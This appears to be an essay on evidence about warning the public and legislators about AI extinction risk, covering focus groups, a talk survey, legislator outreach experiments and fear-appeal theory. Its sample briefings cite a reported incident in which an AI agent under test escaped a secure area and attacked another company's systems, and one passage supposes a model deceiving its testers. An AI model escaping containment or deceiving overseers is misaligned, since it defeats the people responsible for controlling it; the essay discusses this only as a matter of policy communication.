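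Their focus groups also raise a doubt about the winning theme. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may respond better to messages about a catastrophe if they can picture its cause.

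Trippenbach and colleagues think reminders of death make people defensive, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved people in the intended direction, so readers don't simply dismiss such messages. Competing priorities may be a bigger obstacle. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans rejected a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, by a wide margin, was that other problems mattered more.

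Nearer harms could also lead to laws that reduce the larger danger. Outrage over chatbots that harmed teenagers might produce a law requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections, which would also be useful for more dangerous systems. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that legislators might stop at parental controls. Those legislators might then believe they had dealt with AI, which is a good reason to mention the larger danger from the start.

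Whether campaigners need to mention extinction probably depends on what they are asking for. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six policies, including government testing and incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Campaigners who want incident reporting may therefore not need to convince anyone that humanity could die out, but those who want to stop the development of superintelligence have to justify a much larger sacrifice, and warning about lost jobs may not be enough.

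### An evening at Harvard

People who have an hour to consider the argument that AI could cause human extinction may respond differently from people who read five headlines. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares also co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of this risk. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument with Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

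Before and after the event, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The table omits the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
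|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers may have changed their views most because the argument was new to them and persuasive, or because they didn't yet know the objections to it. They are the most relevant group because most ministers also know little about the subject. But there were only 15 of them, and all had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction.

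The study had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they thought the speaker wanted them to. If the 40 other people who answered only before the talk did not change their minds, the average increase was about 4 points instead of 6. Nobody asked the audience again a month later. The study shows that a talk can change estimates, but the change is no evidence that the new estimates are more accurate. A good speaker arguing the other side might have lowered them just as much.

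### Emails and briefings to legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the best experiment on people in power. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email all of America's roughly 7,300 state legislators. Some received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. The researchers counted who clicked on a link and who registered for or attended a webinar.

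*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that stories increased engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent compared with the background email. These are relative increases, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, 67 would have responded to a story and 64 to expert information. The researchers consider stories and expert information equally effective. Legislators also responded equally to ethical and economic messages.

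Random assignment makes this good evidence that either kind of message attracts legislators' attention. The experiment did not measure whether legislators changed their minds or their votes, and an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator. The emails also covered competition with China and wrongful arrests, not a catastrophe. Legislators probably had fewer fixed opinions about AI when the emails were sent. Schiff notes in *How new issues become polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan but that later events have put this in doubt.

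The most detailed account of warning legislators about extinction comes from Leticia García Martínez, a campaigner who leads the parliamentary work of ControlAI, a British group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that one in three of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed agreed to support its campaign statement. Most of the parliamentarians knew AI only from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT, and their small staffs had no time to research it. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, also by García Martínez, reports that by February 2026 ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings and its campaign had over 100 supporters.

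Parliamentarians could sign the statement in good conscience even if they thought extinction very unlikely. It reports that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The signatures show that many parliamentarians will sign a text containing the word "extinction", although staff and members had told ControlAI that nobody would.

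The fullest assessment of the campaign, lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose. They count 125 signatures by 5 May 2026 and report that about 48.5 percent of the politicians who weren't supporters before a meeting later signed. They rank ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed, but that ranking depends partly on which politicians they count. The People's Pledge, which demanded a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year. ControlAI's total includes the House of Lords and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and it had only about 46 supporters in the Commons after 16 months. However, the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a familiar cause, and ControlAI had neither.

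The share of briefed politicians who sign seems to have risen from a third to nearly half. ControlAI may have become better at briefing, or supporters may have introduced it to sympathetic colleagues. García Martínez writes that support spread more easily once 40 to 50 members had signed. This fits research described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. The research found that American legislators voted more often with their usual allies on a subject after those allies joined the committee responsible for it.

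Nobody knows how many of the 125 would have supported regulation without a briefing, and those who agreed to meet a campaigner were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation. ControlAI could find out by randomly choosing which members to approach first, then comparing what the two groups say in Parliament before it approaches the rest.

The campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, though such bills very rarely become law. Companies also have much better access to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministers' meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

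### Fear and the power to act

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A 1992 theory by the psychologist Kim Witte suggests why this question matters. It concerns fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people. According to Witte, people first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If not, they ignore it. If so, they judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out, two beliefs that Witte calls efficacy. People with high efficacy try to reduce the danger, while those with low efficacy try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever raised it.

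Later research supports part of the theory. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined fear-appeal studies with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, fear appeals had a modest effect in the intended direction, and the effect was larger when the message told people what to do. But the researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, so Witte's prediction about frightened people who feel helpless is less well supported. Many of the studies were also about health, so the findings may apply less to senators, who need colleagues to pass a law, than to smokers, who can quit without anyone's permission.

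A story can convince people that political action works. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment on climate policy with about 6,000 people. A short fictional film about climate campaigners strengthened people's belief that government responds to citizens. The increase was 0.5 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 69th percentile. Learning about a major American climate law strengthened the same belief by only 0.07 standard deviations. The film also increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19 percent, while the information alone did not affect climate advocacy. Page and colleagues think emotions may have contributed, so the change in belief may not explain the film's whole effect.

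Witte's theory can be applied to an imaginary two-minute briefing for an American senator. A poor version might go like this:

> Senator, within five years, AI will kill everyone on Earth, including your children. The frontier labs are racing towards recursive self-improvement, and nobody has solved inner alignment. Once a misaligned superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, we will have lost. My p(doom) is 90 percent, and every serious expert agrees with me. Anyone who tells you otherwise either works for the companies or hasn't understood the argument. An AI could design a virus that spreads for a month without symptoms. Then, in a single week, every hospital in your state would fill up. The power would fail. You would ring your daughter and she wouldn't answer. That is what these people are building, and they know it. You saw an AI agent escape from OpenAI in July, which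 proves we have already lost control. I realise that Congress is gridlocked, that China will never stop and that the companies would ignore any law you passed. Some of my friends have stopped saving for retirement. But I thought somebody should tell you, and I hope you'll remember this conversation when it happens.

A better version might go like this:

> Senator, I work for a group that wants stricter rules on AI, so I hope you'll check what I say with someone who disagrees, and I can give you two names. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had got out of a secure area and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice. This shows that a leading company can lose track of its own system, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is coming. Companies are now building much more capable systems, and some of their own scientists fear that people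 could permanently lose control of one. Millions of people could die, or in the worst case everyone. Experts disagree about how likely that is. One panel gave dangerous AI capabilities about a one in five chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, but it counted huge financial losses as well as deaths. Forecasters who considered only disasters that kill 800 million people put the chance well below 1 percent. No federal AI law makes companies report these escapes to the government, and you can change that without settling the argument about likelihood. We have drafted a one-page bill that would give companies 72 hours to report, and airlines already have to report serious incidents. The bill would let you see whether escapes are becoming more common before you decide on anything stricter, though it wouldn't make AI safe. Could your staff read it this week, and would you ask about reporting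 at the next hearing?

In the poor version, the speaker describes a terrifying threat and then tells the senator that nothing she does will matter. If Witte is right, she will want to end the conversation and may decide the speaker is a crank. The poor version also contains jargon she can't repeat to a colleague, a false claim that experts agree, and a scene about her daughter that adds fear but no evidence. In the better version, the speaker gives her a task within her power and explains what it would achieve. The week's delay comes from *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), and the briefing includes "reportedly" because OpenAI may dispute it.

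Nobody has tested either version. The better one might fail because it is less frightening, and a busy senator could agree to the bill and forget the danger. The two versions also differ in so many ways that comparing them would not show which difference mattered. A proper test of Witte's theory would use four briefings, with a strong or mild threat and with or without the bill. If the theory is right, the strong threat should lead to more action than the mild one mainly when the briefing includes the bill.

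### Choosing the evidence and the words

Campaigners also have to choose between numbers and scenarios. Numbers let leaders compare AI with other dangers, but managers tend to think in scenarios, which also help people think of harms they would otherwise miss. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), participants who only answered questions named a narrow range of harms, mostly to do with health, loss of services and privacy. Their answers were as varied as if they had named about 5 types of harm equally often. The equivalent figure was about 8 for participants who read stories and about 13 for those who also discussed them, though a wider range of harms is not necessarily more accurate.

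Vivid detail can also make a scenario feel more likely, even though each added detail tends to make it less likely. If a scenario requires five events, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only 33 percent. A briefer can reduce this problem by presenting the scenario as one example of how things might go wrong and giving a separate estimate of the overall danger.

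Industry insiders know the technology, but listeners may suspect their motives. In its first round of tests, Engagious used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. García Martínez, however, has found that British parliamentarians often pay attention when they see such names among the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement. If they suspect hype, she points to independent scientists and to employees who gave up shares to speak out. These sources have less to gain from alarm, though some know less about the newest models. Citing both insiders and these sources lets a listener see whether the two groups agree.

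For its second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI agent's break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future catastrophes seem plausible. This suggests that a demonstration can persuade people who are unmoved by an appeal to authority. The evidence is limited because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and gave no scores in its summary.

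A demonstration can show only what AI does now, so a leader needs an argument to connect it with what a more capable system might do later. Demonstrations can also mislead. If a model deceives its testers in one run out of 100 and a senator sees only a video of that run, she will probably think deception is common. The person showing her the video should tell her about the other 99 runs.

The choice between "existential risk" and "tail risk" also affects what a listener understands. In finance, a tail risk is a rare, extreme outcome. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees recommended similar language, which suits people who already plan for floods and market crashes. ControlAI collected signatures with a blunt statement, but it never tried a milder one on similar members, which might have attracted far more signatures or far fewer.

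"Tail risk" also implies that the danger is unlikely, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent would mislead a minister by using the term. Someone worried about a cyberattack that kills thousands would likewise mislead her by calling such an attack existential. "National security threat" gets the attention of defence officials, but they may think of an enemy using AI and miss the possibility that nobody controls it.

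### Warning people honestly

Someone who predicts a catastrophe that doesn't come may be ignored the next time. How much credibility the person should lose depends on how confident the prediction was. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a scientist's estimate is right and a 50 percent chance that there is practically no danger. If the scientist gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years and nothing happens, the official's confidence in the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent. If the scientist gave a 95 percent chance, it should fall to about 5 percent.

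Politicians may not make this distinction. They may remember only that a scientist warned of disaster and was wrong, so critics of such warnings have a fair point. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive, and replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Both could be right, since a danger may deserve attention even if some people exaggerate it. Scientists can protect themselves by writing down a probability, a date and the events that would change their minds. Playing the danger down to seem moderate is also risky, because people lose even more trust in someone who knew of a danger and hid it.

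A campaigner can honestly tailor a message, talking to one senator about China and another about corporate power, if both concerns are real and neither senator would come away with a false belief. Tailoring becomes manipulation when the message works by misleading people or by preventing them from thinking, as the scene about the senator's daughter does. García Martínez tells other advocates not to change their message to please a party, partly because politicians will notice the inconsistency, but that practical reason wouldn't restrain someone who was confident of not being caught.

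Leading with nearer harms needs particular care. A campaigner who fears extinction might use a teenager's suicide to win support for safety tests. If the tests would also protect teenagers, parents who support the tests get something they want, even if the campaigner has a further aim. If the tests would do nothing for teenagers, the campaigner is using their deaths to promote a policy with a different purpose. Parents can judge this only if the campaigner tells them about both aims.
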